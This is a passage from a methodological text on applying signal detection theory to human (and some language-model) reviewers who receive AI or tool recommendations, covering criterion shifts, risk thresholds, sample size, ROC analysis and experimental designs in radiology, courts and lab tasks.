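The criterion is in standard deviations of evidence, which says little about how much risk the radiologist accepts. To convert it, the analyst needs to know how strongly a scan exactly at the criterion points to disease. That is β, the height of the bad-case curve at the criterion divided by the height of the good-case curve. The logarithms of the two heights are −(c − d'/2)²/2 and −(c + d'/2)²/2, apart from a constant they share. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

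ln β = d' × c

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case at the criterion is bad are β times the odds before anyone looks at it. If π is the base rate and p* is the risk threshold, then

p* / (1 − p*) = β × π / (1 − π)

Suppose 5% of scans at the hospital show disease, so the starting odds are 0.053. Without the recommendation, c is 0, so β is 1 and her threshold is 5.0%. With it, ln β is 1.67 × (−0.45), or −0.75, so β is 0.47. The odds at the criterion are then 0.025, which is a threshold of 2.4%. By the cost rule, she now acts as if missing a disease were 40 times as bad as calling back a healthy patient, up from 19 times without the recommendation.

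Among 1,000 scans, she now catches 5 more of the 50 diseased patients and calls back about 143 more of the 950 healthy ones. That is about 29 needless callbacks for each extra disease found. If missing a disease is less than 29 times as harmful as a needless callback, the recommendation has made her decisions worse on balance, even though she misses half as many diseases and still tells diseased scans from healthy ones as well as before.

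The conversion assumes that she knows the base rate. If she thinks 10% of scans show disease, her thresholds are 10% and 5.0%. The change on the log-odds scale is −0.75 whichever base rate is right, so the analyst can estimate the change in her threshold more safely than the threshold itself. This works only if the recommendation doesn't change her belief about the base rate. If the tool flags many scans, she may come to believe that disease is common, which would lower her criterion without changing how much risk she accepts.

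A real change in the base rate should also move her criterion. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on how many bad cases there are, so c does not change automatically when the mix does. But a reviewer with a fixed risk threshold needs stronger evidence when disease is rarer. If her threshold stays at 5% while the base rate falls from 5% to 2%, β rises from 1 to 2.6 and c from 0 to 0.56. Her hit rate drops to 61% and her false-alarm rate to 8%, so she looks more lenient even though she accepts the same risk as before. A recommendation likewise changes the odds for each case, so a reviewer who treats it as evidence will use different criteria after advice to accept and advice to reject.

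Tests often contain far more bad cases than everyday work does, which can mislead the analyst in two ways. If the radiologist knows that half of the test scans show disease and keeps her 5% threshold, she should reject over 99% of the diseased scans and 82% of the healthy ones, which is very different from her usual behaviour. If she does not know this, perhaps because the hospital has planted the scans in her ordinary work, she will use her usual criterion. The analyst should then use the hospital's base rate in the conversion, because the test's 50% rate would give thresholds of 50% and 32%.

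The conversion matters most when sensitivity changes as well. Stanislaw and Todorov count it as an advantage of c that, unlike β, it is unaffected by changes in d'. This makes c useful for describing where the criterion sits between the curves, but a reviewer with a fixed risk threshold has to move her criterion when her information improves. Suppose the radiologist has a threshold of 10% and the base rate is 5%, so that ln β is 0.75. With a d' of 1.68, her criterion is 0.44. A tool that raises her d' to 2.5 lowers the criterion to 0.30, although her risk threshold is still 10%. If d' has changed, the analyst should therefore compare risk thresholds as well as values of c.

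For a reviewer with almost no sensitivity, the conversion gives no useful answer. Someone who rejects 90% of scans without looking at them has a d' of 0 and a c of −1.28. Her β is 1, which the conversion turns into a threshold equal to the base rate of 5%. But she can't tell the scans apart, so to her each one carries the same 5% risk, and her threshold could be anywhere below that.

### Standard errors and sample size

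The hit rate comes from the bad cases and the false-alarm rate from the good ones, so their errors are independent if the decisions are. The delta method gives the variance of each z-score. With n_B bad cases,

Var(z(H)) ≈ H(1 − H) / [n_B × φ(z(H))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The formula for F is the same with the number of good cases, n_G. Because c is half of the sum of the two z-scores with its sign reversed,

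Var(c) ≈ ¼[Var(z(H)) + Var(z(F))]

The variance of d' is the same sum without the quarter, so its standard error is always twice that of c.

For the radiologist working alone, φ(0.84) is 0.28. With 100 bad and 100 good cases, each z-score has a variance of 0.16/(100 × 0.078), or 0.0204. The standard error of c is √(0.0408/4), or 0.10, and the standard error of d' is 0.20. With the recommendation, the standard error of c is slightly larger, 0.11.

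The estimated shift of −0.45 then has a 95% interval from −0.74 to −0.16, which is good evidence that the criterion moved. The interval for the change in d' runs from −0.59 to 0.56, so this test would not establish that the recommendation left her sensitivity unchanged, and she could have lost a third of it. Researchers who report a significant change in the criterion but not in sensitivity should give both intervals, because the test is only half as precise for sensitivity as for the criterion.

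To plan a study, let V be the variance of c multiplied by the number of bad cases, with an equal number of good ones. Here V is 1.02. To detect a shift of δ between two independent conditions with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 2 × V × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

bad cases and as many good ones. A shift of 0.2 requires 400 of each per condition, or 1,600 decisions in all. A shift of 0.1 requires four times as many. Benk and Miller's word puzzles produced shifts between 0.19 and 0.34, so a study with a few dozen cases per condition would probably miss effects of that size.

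If bad cases are rare, their small number limits the precision of the estimates. A hospital that uses its ordinary scans, 5% of which show disease, would need about 4,200 scans per condition to match the precision of 800 in a balanced test.

The calculation also treats all the decisions as independent, but decisions by the same person are correlated. If reviewers' criteria vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 and different people work in the two conditions, a study would need about 63 reviewers in each condition to detect a shift of 0.2, no matter how many scans each one reads. Having the same people work in both conditions removes stable differences between reviewers from the comparison.

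The intervals rely on estimates of c and d' being roughly normally distributed. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d'* (Hautus, 1995) tested this for d' with simulated data. Most of the distributions did not differ significantly from normal, but distributions did depart from normal when there were few trials, the criterion was extreme or the true d' was large. A bootstrap is safer in those conditions.

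### Unequal spreads and the ROC curve

Diseased scans may vary more than healthy ones, since they range from a faint early tumour to an obvious late one. Stanislaw and Todorov particularly doubt the assumption of equal spread. If it is wrong, d' changes whenever the criterion moves.

Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for good cases, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for bad ones. A radiologist who rejects cases above 1 has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so her d' is 1.67. If a recommendation leads her to reject cases above 0, the rates rise to 91% and 50%, and her d' falls to 1.33. The evidence she gets from the scans has not changed, but an analyst who assumed equal spreads would report that the recommendation had made her less sensitive.

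The analyst cannot detect this problem from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, because the model now has three unknowns. Confidence ratings provide more rates. The radiologist marks each scan as surely healthy, possibly diseased, probably diseased or surely diseased, instead of answering yes or no. The analyst then calculates the rates she would have had if she had rejected only the scans in the top category, then the top two, then the top three. With cut-offs at 2, 1 and 0, the example gives the following results.

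| Scans counted as rejected | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | z(F) | z(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely diseased | 2% | 50% | −2 | 0 |
| Probably diseased or higher | 16% | 75% | −1 | 0.67 |
| Possibly diseased or higher | 50% | 91% | 0 | 1.33 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A change in the criterion moves the reviewer along her curve, while a change in sensitivity moves her to a different curve. If the analyst plots z-scores instead of rates, the bell-curve model predicts a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the good cases divided by that of the bad cases, which here is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A slope of 1 would support the equal-spread assumption.

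The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal spreads. For bell curves it is

A_z = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

where the intercept is the height of the line at z(F) = 0. In the example that is Φ(1.33/1.20), or 0.87. Given one diseased and one healthy scan, she would find the diseased one more suspicious 87% of the time. This also suggests a direct test, in which the analyst shows reviewers such pairs and asks them to pick the bad case. Wixted recommends pairs for researchers who only want to measure sensitivity, because the person simply chooses the stronger of two signals and needs no criterion. For the same reason, a test with pairs cannot detect a shift in the threshold.

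Unequal spreads affect the risk threshold less than they affect d'. If σ is the standard deviation of the bad cases relative to the good ones, the correct formula is ln β = d' × c − ln σ. At a base rate of 5%, the radiologist's threshold in the example falls from 4.4% to 1.4%, but the equal-spread formula gives a fall from 6.5% to 2.1%. Both levels are wrong, but the change in log-odds is exactly right because ln σ is the same before and after the recommendation. This holds only if the recommendation leaves the spreads unchanged.

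### Hit rates near 100%

A reviewer who rejects every bad case has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually adjust the counts to avoid this. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, separately for the bad and the good cases, whether or not the rates are extreme. Another common rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate.

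These corrections make the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the size of the test. Take a reviewer who rejects every bad case and 40% of the good ones. With the log-linear correction, her estimates are:

| Bad cases and good cases, each | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | −0.87 |
| 100 | 2.8 | −1.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | −1.52 |

Her rates are the same in all three tests, so an analyst who compared 1,000 cases with a recommendation to 100 without one would find a criterion shift that came entirely from the correction.

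Hautus compared the two rules in simulations and found the log-linear correction usually less biased. It always underestimated d', whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. The bias was worst for observers with extreme criteria. With a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials and 0.95 from 400. So if a recommendation made reviewers reject almost everything, the correction alone could make their sensitivity appear to fall.

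Wixted attributes frequent rates of 0 or 1 to a flawed test, which may be too easy or too short, and would rather fix the test than switch to a measure that still works at those rates. A study of thresholds would therefore need bad cases hard enough that reviewers miss some in every condition.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that hit this ceiling. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant, and there was no human comparison group. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and in each of those cases the models could see a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work.

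When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant, the most elaborate claims raised the models' false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The hit rate was 98.6% with no claims and 100% with the most elaborate ones. Chen and colleagues report that c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while d' stayed roughly level, at 2.42 and 2.68. They conclude that the claims shifted the criterion but did not change the models' ability to find errors.

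The rise in false alarms is clear, but the conclusion about sensitivity depends on very few judgments. Each of those hit rates comes from about 285 faulty recommendations, so the difference between 98.6% and 100% is four cases. If the models had missed four in both conditions, d' would have fallen to 1.9 and c only to −1.2. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% and the reported c fell from −1.29 to −2.05, which by the formulas above imply that its d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. A pure shift in the criterion should also have raised the hit rate, but the hit rate can barely rise when a model already catches almost every error. Harder errors would have helped to distinguish a shift in the criterion from a change in sensitivity, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test concealed errors.

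### Errors in the reference answers

The right answers often come from a panel of experts, who make mistakes. Suppose a panel mislabels 10% of the scans in each group of a balanced test, and its mistakes are unrelated to how the scans look to the radiologist. Her measured hit rate is then 90% of her true hit rate plus 10% of her true false-alarm rate, and her measured false-alarm rate is 90% of her true false-alarm rate plus 10% of her true hit rate. Without the recommendation, her d' appears to be 1.29 instead of 1.68. The recommendation appears to move her criterion by −0.39 instead of −0.45.

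A more accurate panel can still distort the estimates more when bad cases are rare. If 5% of scans show disease and the panel is wrong about 5% of the scans of each kind, half of the scans it labels as diseased are healthy. The radiologist working alone then has a measured hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Her d' appears to be 0.84, half its true value, and her c appears to be 0.42, as if she were reluctant to reject. The measured shift in c caused by the recommendation is still −0.39, so the panel's errors distort c itself much more than the shift. With the recommendation, her d' appears to fall to 0.70, which an analyst might mistake for a loss of skill.

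Panels are more likely to err on difficult scans, which the radiologist often gets wrong too. If the panel and the radiologist both overlook the same faint tumours, those scans count as good cases that she correctly accepted, and her sensitivity looks higher than it is.

The tool's recommendations can also bias the reference answers, because experts who saw them before labelling the scans may have copied some of the tool's mistakes. A radiologist who makes the same mistakes by following the tool is then scored as correct, and her d' appears to rise even though she has only become more likely to follow the tool. The experts should therefore label the scans without seeing the tool's output. Biopsy or later follow-up is an even better reference if it covers both the scans the radiologist accepted and those she rejected.

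## Testing whether reviewers use a recommendation as evidence

The radiologist in the earlier example had one criterion for all the scans she read with the tool, but each recommendation is evidence about a particular scan. If the tool is usually right, a scan it advises her to reject is more likely to show disease than one it advises her to accept, so she should need less evidence of her own to reject it. A criterion that moves with the advice can therefore be a sign of good judgement. To tell whether the tool has changed how much risk she accepts, the analyst first has to work out how far her criterion should move if her risk threshold stays the same.

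### The contingent-criterion model

Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that a person working with a tool has two criteria, one for each recommendation. In their model, her sensitivity is the same after either recommendation, and only the amount of evidence she needs changes.

How far the criteria should move depends on the likelihood ratio of the advice, Λ, which is how many times more often the tool gives that advice for a bad case than for a good one. If H_T is the tool's hit rate and F_T its false-alarm rate, then

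After advice to reject: Λ = H_T / F_T

After advice to accept: Λ = (1 − H_T) / (1 − F_T)

By Bayes' rule, the advice multiplies the odds that the case is bad by Λ. The conversion from criterion to risk threshold then becomes

p* / (1 − p*) = β × Λ × π / (1 − π)

If the threshold p* and the base rate π stay the same, β has to fall by the factor Λ. Since ln β = d' × c, the criterion has to move by

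optimal shift = −ln Λ / d'

Suppose a radiologist working alone has a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0, and 10% of scans at her hospital show disease. Her risk threshold is therefore 10%. The tool advises rejection for 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, so Λ is 9 after advice to reject and 1/9 after advice to accept. The optimal shift is ln 9/1.5, or 1.46, so her criterion should be −1.46 after advice to reject and 1.46 after advice to accept.

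Suppose her actual criteria are −0.7 after advice to reject and 0.7 after advice to accept. After advice to reject, the odds of disease are 9 × 1/9, or 1, before she looks at the scan. Her β is e^(−1.05), or 0.35, which gives a threshold of 0.35/1.35, or 26%. After advice to accept, the odds are 1/81 and β is 2.86, which gives a threshold of 3%. Her criterion moved toward the advice both times, but only about half as far as it should have.

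Her overall hit rate is a weighted average of her hit rates after the two kinds of advice, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out. With c_R for her criterion after advice to reject and c_A for the other,

H = H_T × Φ(d'/2 − c_R) + (1 − H_T) × Φ(d'/2 − c_A)

The false-alarm rate has the same form, with F_T in place of H_T and −d'/2 in place of d'/2. The table uses these formulas to compare four ways of using the tool. A missed disease has a weight of 9 and a needless callback has a weight of 1, which matches her 10% threshold.

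| Use of the tool | Implied threshold after advice to reject | Implied threshold after advice to accept | Overall d' | Cost of errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 1% | 1.5 | 408 |
| Shifts by 0.7 | 26% | 3% | 2.4 | 206 |
| Shifts by 1.46 | 10% | 10% | 2.7 | 159 |
| Always copies it | 0% | 100% | 2.6 | 180 |

With a shift of 0.7, the radiologist does much better than she would alone, but worse than if she copied the tool without looking at the scans.

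She would set the same two criteria if she had a 10% threshold throughout but thought that the tool's hit rate was 74% and its false-alarm rate 26%. So the gap between 26% and 3% probably does not mean that she cares less about missed disease when the tool warns her of it. Extra blame for overruling the tool would produce the opposite gap, by lowering her threshold after advice to reject. If she both misjudged the tool's accuracy and faced extra blame, the two effects could cancel, so equal thresholds would not prove that she was weighing the advice correctly.

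The two optimal shifts differ in size when the tool makes one kind of error more often than the other. If it flagged 95% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, advice to accept would be stronger evidence than advice to reject, so the radiologist should shift by 1.76 after advice to accept and by −0.77 after advice to reject.

### How far people shift in experiments

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shift in three experiments with 108 adults. Participants judged whether images of random dots, in a 52 to 48 mix, were mostly orange or mostly blue. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with a simulated tool, after practice in both conditions. Participants knew that the tool was right 93% of the time.

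The tool raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, still below the tool's own accuracy, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' sensitivity with what seven rules for combining a participant's judgement with the tool's would have achieved. The table gives the results for the three experiments together.

| Rule | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
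|---|---|
| Weigh the tool's evidence and one's own by their accuracy | 1.00 |
| Weigh the two equally | 0.92 |
| Set the optimal criterion after each recommendation | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the tool does | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Defer to the tool with a probability of 93% | 0.11 |
| Settle each disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

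Participants outperformed only the coin-flip rule. Using the first two rules requires knowing how strong the tool's evidence is, and the tool displayed a number for this in two of the experiments. Participants apparently ignored the number, since their sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the one without it. One of the experiments with the number also awarded points for correct answers, but this made no clear difference.

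Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent-criterion model and found average criteria of −0.54 and 0.60, compared with optimal values of −1.19 and 1.19. By the formula above, participants treated a tool that was right 93% of the time as if it were right about 78% of the time. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) also write, in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, that people often fall short of the best possible performance with such tools.

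A better tool can widen the gap between people's performance and the optimum. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people tools that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and the two better tools improved their performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, reports that people came closer to the optimum as the tool got worse, but only because the best way to use a nearly useless tool is to ignore it.

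Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested 127 people and varied the tool's reliability and the difficulty of the task between participants. Performance fell furthest below the optimum with the most reliable tool and with the hardest task. This may be because the optimal shift is larger when the tool is more reliable or the task is harder. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, the formula gives an optimal shift of 0.27 with a tool that is right 60% of the time, 1.16 at 85% and 2.12 at 96%. If the task becomes harder and her d' drops to 0.75, each shift doubles. A reviewer who always shifts by about half a unit would therefore be close to the optimum with a poor tool and far short of it with a good one. *Leaving money on the table* attributes the shortfall to participants' failure to rely more on the tool when it was more reliable or the task was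 harder.

People also shift their decision criteria too little when no machine is involved, so distrust of machines cannot be the whole explanation. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants judged faint images under different base rates. They shifted their criteria less than was optimal and fell further short when the images were fainter, with no difference between autistic and non-autistic participants. But McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with a tool used the combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did, so something about machine advice may add to the problem.

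The tools in Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments were all simulated, and the participants had little to lose. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may follow a tool more closely. But the experiments show that people can adjust too little to a tool's advice even when both errors carry the same penalty and nobody blames them for disagreeing. An analyst who finds implied thresholds of 26% and 3% should therefore suspect that the reviewer underweights the advice before concluding that she now weighs the two errors differently.

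### Weighing the advice or copying it

A reviewer's criterion can differ between the two recommendations even if the reviewer does not weigh the advice. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the tool will produce such a difference. They fitted a second model in which participants ignore the tool on some cases and defer to it on others, whatever they see in the image. This model fitted the data as well as the contingent-criterion model did. The two models scored 2374 and 2375 on a measure where lower is better and a gap of at least 3 counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model.

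Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent-criterion model because the alternative, in which people defer to the tool at random, fitted best when the rate of deferring varied evenly from 0 to 100% across people. They find that spread implausible, but this is a weak reason, since people may well differ that much in how often they defer. They also suggest a better test. People who weigh the tool's advice should overrule it more often when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who defer at random should overrule it equally often on clear and unclear cases.

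An analyst can also calculate d' separately after each recommendation. Suppose the radiologist with a d' of 1.5 copies the tool on 47% of scans without looking and ignores it on the rest. After advice to reject, her hit rate is 88% and her false-alarm rate is 59%. These rates give a criterion of −0.70, which a deliberate shift could also produce, but a d' of only 0.95. A deliberate shift would have left her d' at 1.5.

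Response times offer another approach. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, applied a computational model to an air traffic control task in which people detected conflicts between aircraft. The model separates using a tool as an adviser from using it as a more direct trigger for a response. The tool made participants more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Weighing the advice and copying it would both produce this pattern, so accuracy alone could not have shown which one participants were doing.

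The remedy depends on how the radiologist uses the advice. If she weighs it but underestimates the tool's accuracy, telling her the true accuracy might help, although this did not bring Bartlett and McCarley's participants close to the optimum. If she copies the tool on half of the scans, she needs a reason to look at those scans herself.

### When the reviewer and the tool make the same mistakes

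The formula for the optimal shift assumes that the tool's errors are independent of what the reviewer sees, both among bad cases and among good ones. Bartlett and McCarley's tool met this condition by design, because the computer drew the tool's evidence at random given the right answer. A real tool analyses the same scan as the radiologist, so it may miss the same faint tumours.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such overlap from a reanalysis of ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When one person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% if the AI was wrong. If errors were independent and people were equally skilled, the two figures should be about the same.

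A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as a tool can appear to follow its advice even if she has never seen it. Suppose the radiologist works alone while the tool records its advice in the background. She rejects 80% of the diseased scans that the tool flags, but only 50% of those it misses. She also rejects 50% of the healthy scans that it flags and 20% of the others. Overall, her hit rate is 77% and her false-alarm rate is 23%, which correspond to a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of 0. But if the analyst sorts the scans by the hidden advice, her criterion is −0.42 when the tool advises rejecting and 0.42 when it advises accepting. If these values were −0.7 and 0.7 once she could see the advice, seeing it would have moved her criterion by only 0.28 in each direction.

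The remedy is to record the tool's advice in both conditions and to compare her criteria with and without the display. The probit regression from the previous section can do this with one more variable, S, which is ½ when the tool advises rejection and −½ when it advises acceptance, whether or not the reviewer sees it:

z(P(reject)) = b + a × T + g × S + M × (d_b + d_a × T + d_g × S)

T is the right answer, and M is 1 when the reviewer sees the advice. The coefficient g is the gap between the two criteria without the display, and d_g is how much the display widens that gap. Her average criterion changes by −d_b. If the tool makes both errors equally often and the errors are independent, a reviewer who uses it perfectly has a d_g of 2.93 in the example and a d_b of 0. A reviewer who has only become more willing to reject everything has a positive d_b and a d_g of 0. Adding the terms T×S and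 T×S×M lets her sensitivity differ between the two recommendations.

This comparison isolates the effect of displaying the recommendation but does not show how large that effect should be. A reviewer should give the tool's advice no weight if the tool applies her own cutoff to evidence she has already seen. She should follow it every time if she sees a noisier version of what the tool sees and its cutoff fits how she weighs false positives against false negatives. When the reviewer's errors and the tool's errors are not independent, the analyst needs a model of how they overlap before concluding that a shift is too small.

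The analyst should also sort decisions by what the tool advised, not by whether it was right. For the radiologist with criteria of −0.7 and 0.7, sorting by correctness gives a d' of 2.9 when the tool is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, although her d' is 1.5 throughout. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, an experiment with 20 participants, reports that c was lowest when the computer's result was correct, higher when it was incorrect and highest without computer help. Those values do not show how much evidence participants needed after a given result, because the correct results include both marked diseased scans and unmarked healthy ones.

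Estimating two criteria takes more data than estimating one, because the analyst needs cases in which the tool was wrong. Among 100 diseased and 100 healthy scans, a tool that is right 90% of the time wrongly flags only 10 healthy scans. The radiologist's false-alarm rate after advice to reject is estimated from those 10, and the standard error of that criterion is 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the single criterion in the previous section with the same number of scans.

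### A second reading of Benk and Miller

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, the criterion dropped by 0.19 to 0.34, which they interpret as a "hidden bias" that recommendations introduce. But they calculated one criterion for all the answers in a phase, regardless of what the AI advised, so they cannot distinguish bias from participants using the recommendations as evidence.

The fitted baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, meaning that participants were strongly reluctant to say a theme was present. Suppose a participant working alone has that criterion and a d' of 1.0, and the AI is right 70% of the time whether a theme is present or absent. Three different changes would each lower the pooled criterion by about the same amount.

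| Response to the AI | Pooled c | Pooled d' | c after the AI reports a theme | c after it reports none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 1.16 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Needs less evidence, whatever the advice | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighs the advice correctly | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| Copies 15% of the AI's answers | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.26 |

The second row shows the bias that Benk and Miller describe. In the third row, the participant accepts the same risk as before. Her two criteria move equally far in opposite directions, but the pooled criterion falls because she is so reluctant to say yes that encouragement changes more of her answers than discouragement does. The participant in the last row has kept the same standard of evidence.

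The study found no significant effect on d', which is some evidence against the third row, since good use of the advice should have raised sensitivity by about 0.3. The standard error of the change in c was 0.06. If the standard error for d' was twice that, as it usually is, the study had about a 70% chance of detecting such a gain. The rows for bias and copying fit the results better, but the reported data are not enough to distinguish between them.

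The small number of trials makes the estimates less reliable. Each participant solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. If half of the puzzles had a theme, one extra "yes" on a themed puzzle would raise the hit rate by 20 percentage points. A participant with the baseline criterion and a d' of 1.0 would have a 78% chance of no false alarms in a phase, so for most people the estimate would depend on the correction for extreme rates. With a 70% accurate AI, each person saw only about three wrong recommendations per phase, too few to estimate two criteria per person. A hierarchical model of everyone's answers, sorted by the AI's advice, could estimate both criteria for each group.

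Two of Benk and Miller's other conclusions are open to similar doubts. Participants who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their criteria between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Benk and Miller describe the recommendations as a moving anchor, but the feedback in the first phase could also have taught participants that the AI was worth heeding. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because task knowledge did not predict the criterion. That result concerns the criterion's level, and to test susceptibility they would need to compare how much the criterion shifts in people with more and less task knowledge.

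They advise designers to preserve stable, independent standards of evidence. This makes sense if the recommendation adds no information to what the reviewer already has. Otherwise, a reviewer whose criterion never moves wastes that information.

### Judging the advice instead of the case

Signal detection theory can also describe how a person decides whether to trust the tool. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat an error in the AI's output as the signal in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Sensitivity is then how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, and bias is their tendency to report errors. The paper extends this to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an output can count as an error.

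Berger and colleagues use the same idea with the labels reversed. A hit means taking correct advice and a false alarm means taking wrong advice, so a positive c means reluctance to take advice. They count only cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Across the ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, participants took 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. Those averages give a d' of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. If the signal were an error by the AI, as in Langer and colleagues' analysis, the same behaviour would give a c of −0.63.

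People in these datasets were therefore poor at recognising good advice and reluctant to take advice in general. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time, and they ended up with the right answer about 52% of the time. On average, they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, though this would not hold for every task, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to use the difference between the groups to infer how often people took advice. Across 16 versions of the tasks in which the AI explained its answer, they found no clear overall change in sensitivity or bias.

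These values of d' and c cannot be compared with those for decisions about cases. Suppose the radiologist with a d' of 1.5 first judges each scan alone, then sees the advice and applies criteria of −0.7 and 0.7 to the same evidence. Among the scans on which she first disagreed with the tool, she follows the advice 68% of the time when it is correct and 33% of the time when it is wrong. By Berger and colleagues' method, her d' is 0.9 and her c is 0. Her sensitivity looks lower because the method leaves out the easier scans, on which she and the tool agreed at first. Her bias looks neutral although she gives the advice only about half the weight she should.

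If the analyst wants to know how much evidence or risk the reviewer accepts, the signal should be a bad case, with a separate criterion for each type of recommendation. The average of the two criteria shows her general readiness to reject, and half the gap between them shows how far she moves toward the advice. If the analyst wants to know whether she can catch the tool's mistakes, the signal should be an error by the tool. Using this signal obscures her general readiness to reject, because a reviewer who rejects more of everything follows more advice to reject and less advice to accept, and the two changes largely cancel out.

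## Comparing decisions with and without the recommendation

To measure how a recommendation affects a judge's decision, an analyst has to know what the judge would have decided without it. A judge can decide a case for the first time only once, so the analyst compares decisions across cases, judges or dates, and tries to ensure that the recommendation is the only relevant difference between them.

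### Choosing what to randomise

The simplest experiment randomises which cases are shown with a recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw a defendant's score from a pretrial risk tool only if the case number was even. Because the same judge decides both groups of cases, her general strictness cancels out of the comparison.

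An experiment can also randomise by reviewer, so that some judges always see the recommendation and others never do. This is closer to what would happen if the court adopted the tool, but a few unusually strict judges in one group can distort the result, so the study needs many judges.

When researchers randomise by period, the whole court uses the tool in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others. A gradual rise in crime then affects both conditions about equally, which a before-and-after comparison can't guarantee. However, in the weeks without the tool, judges may still remember what they learned in the weeks with it.

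In a fourth design, judges decide each case twice, once before the advice appears and once after. Both decisions concern the same defendant, so the case mix cannot differ. But a judge may stick to her first answer to seem consistent, or take less care over it because she knows that advice is coming. She also gets a second look at the file, which could change her mind even without advice. Suppose judges reverse 6% of their decisions after seeing the advice, and a comparison group that looks again without advice reverses 2%. The advice then accounts for about 4 percentage points, but an analyst without the comparison group would attribute all 6 to it.

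The analyst also has to choose what to vary. Comparing a court that has a tool with one that doesn't measures the effect of everything the tool brings, including the score, the recommendation and the reminder to think about risk. To isolate the recommendation, the analyst needs one group of judges who see only the score and another who see the same score with a recommendation. Even this comparison may miss part of the effect because, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test the patient.

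### When advice on one case affects another

Randomising by case works only if advice on one case leaves the judge's other decisions alone. Raji and Liu doubt that it does. In their model, each judge has a decision she would make by herself, and when the advice differs from it, she follows the advice with a certain probability, which they call her responsiveness. Earlier studies mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases she has already seen, in one of three ways:

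- It rises with the share of cases on which she has seen advice, because people like to decide consistently and may ignore a tool they see only now and then.
- It falls with the share of cases on which the tool has warned of high risk, because she can act on only so many warnings.
- It falls with the share of cases on which she has seen the tool make a mistake.

In the simplest version of the first model, a judge's responsiveness (how often she follows advice that differs from her own view) is b + a × s, where s is the share of cases with advice. Suppose that b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants the court accepts by 20 percentage points. If the judge sees advice on half of her cases, her responsiveness is 50% and the experiment finds an effect of 10 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, her responsiveness rises to 70%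 and the effect rises to 14 points.

The second model gives the opposite error, an overestimate of the effect of full adoption. The reviewer's responsiveness starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.3 times the share of all cases that carry a warning. If half of the recommendations are warnings, the effect measured in the experiment is 10.5 points, but the effect of full adoption is 9 points.

To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who followed these rules. The estimated effect on decisions about non-white women changed by a factor of up to ten depending on how the advice was divided among the judges, while the estimate for white men hardly changed. These simulations are not evidence that real judges follow the rules.

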